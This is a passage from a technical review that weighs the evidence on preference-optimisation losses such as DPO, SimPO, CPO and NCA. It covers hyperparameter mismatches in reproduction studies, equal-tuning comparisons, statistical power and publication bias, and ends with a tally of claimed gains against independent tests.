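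After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.6, 49.4 and 48.2. The paper gives the standard deviation as 0.61 points, but that divides the squared deviations by three. Dividing by two, as is usual for a sample of three, gives 0.75. If the true standard deviation were 0.75 for every loss, the experiment could detect a difference of about 1.5 points without correcting for multiple comparisons. But three runs are too few to establish this. The 95% interval for DPO's true standard deviation runs from about 0.4 to 4.7 points, and KTO and SimPO, which Li also retrained, each had a standard deviation of about 2.2. Li did not retrain cDPO, CPO or FocalPO.

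### One task and one set of settings

Li's preference pairs come from mathematics problems with known answers, so they probably contain few wrong labels for label smoothing to correct. Training was also short. The listed settings imply about 150 model updates per run, which leaves little time for the memorisation that smoothing can prevent.

The results also depend on the task and on which answer formats the scoring program accepts. In a smaller comparison of five training methods, Li found a spread of 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder test. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO beat DPO 85.8% to 83.9% when answers had to follow the required format, but DPO won 85.0% to 81.0% when the program accepted other formats.

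Li did not tune each loss separately but aimed to use each method's published default settings. SimPO's settings differed from its defaults, which matters because SimPO produced the only significant difference. SimPO scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token, then subtracts a target γ from the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. To meet the target, the chosen response's average log-probability must be higher by at least γ/β. Equivalently, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least exp(γ/β) times that of the rejected response.

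Several teams have published SimPO settings. Meng and colleagues recommend values that worked across all their models. *Dr. SoW* (2024) searched for settings on each of its data sets, and *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) tuned SimPO independently. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) used SimPO as a baseline and gave every method the same β.

| Source | β | γ/β | Required ratio of token probabilities |
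|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 2.0–2.5 | 0.2–0.75 | 1.2–2.1 |
| *Dr. SoW* | 10–18 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* | 1.0–1.5 | 0.8–1.2 | 2.2–3.3 |
| Li | 0.1 | 5 | 148 |
| *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* | 0.01 | 1,000 | About 10<sup>434</sup> |

The last two targets are out of reach in practice, so Li's SimPO largely loses the weighting that normally reduces the gradient on pairs the model has already learned. With Li's settings, a pair whose responses have equal average log-probabilities gets a gradient weight of 0.62. If the chosen response gains a large lead of 1 per token, the weight falls only to 0.60. With a β of 2.5 and the same γ, it would fall to 0.12.

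*A Practical Analysis* found SimPO robust to changes in its settings, while *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes it as highly sensitive to β. Both can be right if SimPO works well over a moderate range of settings and badly outside it. Li's settings still gave the highest strict-format score at 7 billion parameters, so they don't fail everywhere. But the 11.5-point deficit at 1.5 billion parameters doesn't fairly measure how SimPO performs when used as its developers recommend.

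### Comparisons with equal tuning

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms with the same tuning budget, trying three values for each of three settings per algorithm. The more than 3,500 training runs used models with 2 billion parameters, which learned either to summarise Reddit posts or to answer Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. For the algorithms that learn directly from feedback, the table shows how often a larger judge model preferred the trained model to the SFT model.

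| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| GPO | 64% | 49% |
| DRO | 61% | 58% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| EXO | 51% | 48% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

No alternative in this group beat DPO on either task. The study did not include focal loss, label smoothing, mixup or a curriculum. Of the methods it tested, SLiC is the most similar to focal loss, because its hinge loss also ignores easy pairs. But SLiC differs from DPO in other ways too, such as having no reference model, so we can't attribute its poor result to the hinge alone. In Li's comparison, a hinge version of DPO did as well as the original.

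Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, so the gap between two methods has a margin of error of more than nine points either way. IPO's 18-point deficit in dialogue is well outside that margin, but many of the other gaps are not. Spangher and colleagues also estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, they shrink every true gap to 40% of its size, so a real advantage of ten points would appear as four.

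The version of DPO in this comparison collects new preferences during training, while standard DPO learns from a fixed data set. It also uses β differently. In two of the three training setups, it did best with β at zero, a value at which a model trained with the standard DPO loss would learn nothing. Its high ranking is therefore only indirect evidence about standard DPO.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, used a more standard setup, comparing eight losses on fixed preference pairs with at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Tuning β made a large difference for some losses. It raised the win rate of ASFT, which originally had no β, by 43 points on Reddit summaries. After tuning, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons on that task, and ASFT won 87%.

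The differences between the losses were clearer on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. SimPO scored 21.5 on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 19.0, though this difference is within the sampling error. SimPO was at least competitive with DPO when properly tuned, which supports the view that the settings used in Li's comparison contributed to SimPO's poor result there.

### Contrastive losses in other hands

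Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested NCA, the noise-contrastive loss that anchors each response's score separately. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, NCA had led DPO by ten points on reasoning with Mistral-7B. In the new comparison, it scored 15.1 on Arena-Hard with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 3.9 points below DPO. That gap alone is within the sampling error for 500 prompts. But on every chat measure, with both the Llama model and Mistral-7B, all four losses that depend on the difference between two responses beat all four that treat each response separately. If the grouping made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance once in 70 times on any one measure.

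NCA's earlier advantage also did not appear in their mathematics experiments. With Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the losses based on differences performed as well as or better than the others. On the easier task of summarizing Reddit posts, NCA and DPO performed almost equally well.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that NCA's main selling point is also a weakness. DPO pushes the two scores equally in opposite directions, while NCA's pushes need not cancel out, and much of their effect can be to shift both scores in the same direction instead of separating them. This may take up capacity that the model could use to rank hard pairs, a hypothesis they support with small-scale experiments.

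CPO, the contrastive method developed for translation, has been tested more often as a chat baseline. Meng and colleagues report that they tuned every method thoroughly before comparing it with SimPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | CPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8 | 23.8 | 16.3 | 22.6 |
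| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2 | 10.8 | 15.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3 | 28.9 | 32.6 | 28.8 |

CPO scored lower than DPO on the length-controlled measure in all four cases, and in three of them the gap was larger than the sampling error. Its one win was on Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length, and Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's on average. The method they were promoting was SimPO, so they had no obvious reason to favour DPO over CPO.

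Pang and colleagues also found that CPO did no better than DPO and sometimes did worse. They probably judged the models that the SimPO team had released, so this adds a second judge but not a second training run. Li did train new models and found a small positive result for CPO on mathematics, but its interval includes zero. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that CPO does not improve on DPO in general chat, but they are not evidence about translation.

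### The tally

The table separates methods that apply the same technique in different ways. "Neutral" means that the testers had no competing method to promote.

| Technique | Claimed gain | Independent tests found | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss in reward models | None measured by InternLM2's developers | One neutral ablation, in *Skywork-Reward* | 0.2 points below Bradley-Terry, within error | Weak: one run per loss |
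| Focal loss in DPO (FocalPO) | 1.9 and 6.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 | One neutral test, by Li | 2.7 points below DPO on mathematics, not significant | Weak: one task, doubtful seeds |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | Less harm from wrong labels | One neutral test, by Li, and several by rivals | 1.0 point above DPO, not significant; usually below DPO in rivals' tests | Moderate evidence against it for random flips, weak otherwise |
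| Noise correction (rDPO) | Reward of 0.99 against 0.88 for DPO with 40% of labels flipped | Two by rivals, and possibly one by Li | Clearly better than DPO in one rival's tests, mixed in the other's | Conflicting |
| Mixup | 0.1 to 0.5 points over fine-tuning (MergeMix) | One by a rival, on robot movements (MCP) | No clear advantage over ordinary training | Very weak: a different method and task |
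| Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) | Better translations | One neutral test, by Li, and one by a rival with new training | No significant gain on mathematics; below DPO in chat on the length-controlled measure | Moderate evidence of no gain in chat |
| Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) | Ten points on reasoning with Mistral-7B | One neutral test, by Gorbatovski and colleagues, and one by a rival | Below DPO in chat on larger models; no lead in mathematics | Moderate |
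| Curriculum learning | 6.7 and 12.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 (Selective DPO) | One of Selective DPO and one of training order, both by rivals | Selective DPO's lead disappeared; easy-first order reduced harmful responses by 4.2 points | Mixed, with no neutral test |

No neutral test in the table reproduced a claimed gain with statistical significance. For most rows, this is because little testing has been done. The comparisons by Li, Spangher and Gorbatovski did not include mixup or a curriculum, and FocalPO has not had a neutral test on chat, where its developers reported their largest gain. The strongest positive results from outside a method's own team come from Qu and colleagues, for rDPO, and Kumar and colleagues, for easy-first ordering. Both teams used these methods as baselines for their own.

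The tally can't include unpublished experiments. Suppose 40 teams try a technique that has no effect. On average, one of them will find an improvement that passes the usual significance test, and that team will have much more reason to publish than the other 39.

Selective publication also exaggerates gains that are real. On AlpacaEval 2, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 4.9 points to be significant. If a technique truly adds one point, any significant gain its developers report will be at least about five times the true gain. A later test will probably find a much smaller effect, even if neither team made a mistake.

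Companies' private experiments are missing too. Meta disclosed that it had dropped the margin term from its reward loss, but other developers may have tried focal loss or a curriculum without disclosing it, whether they abandoned the technique or still use it successfully.
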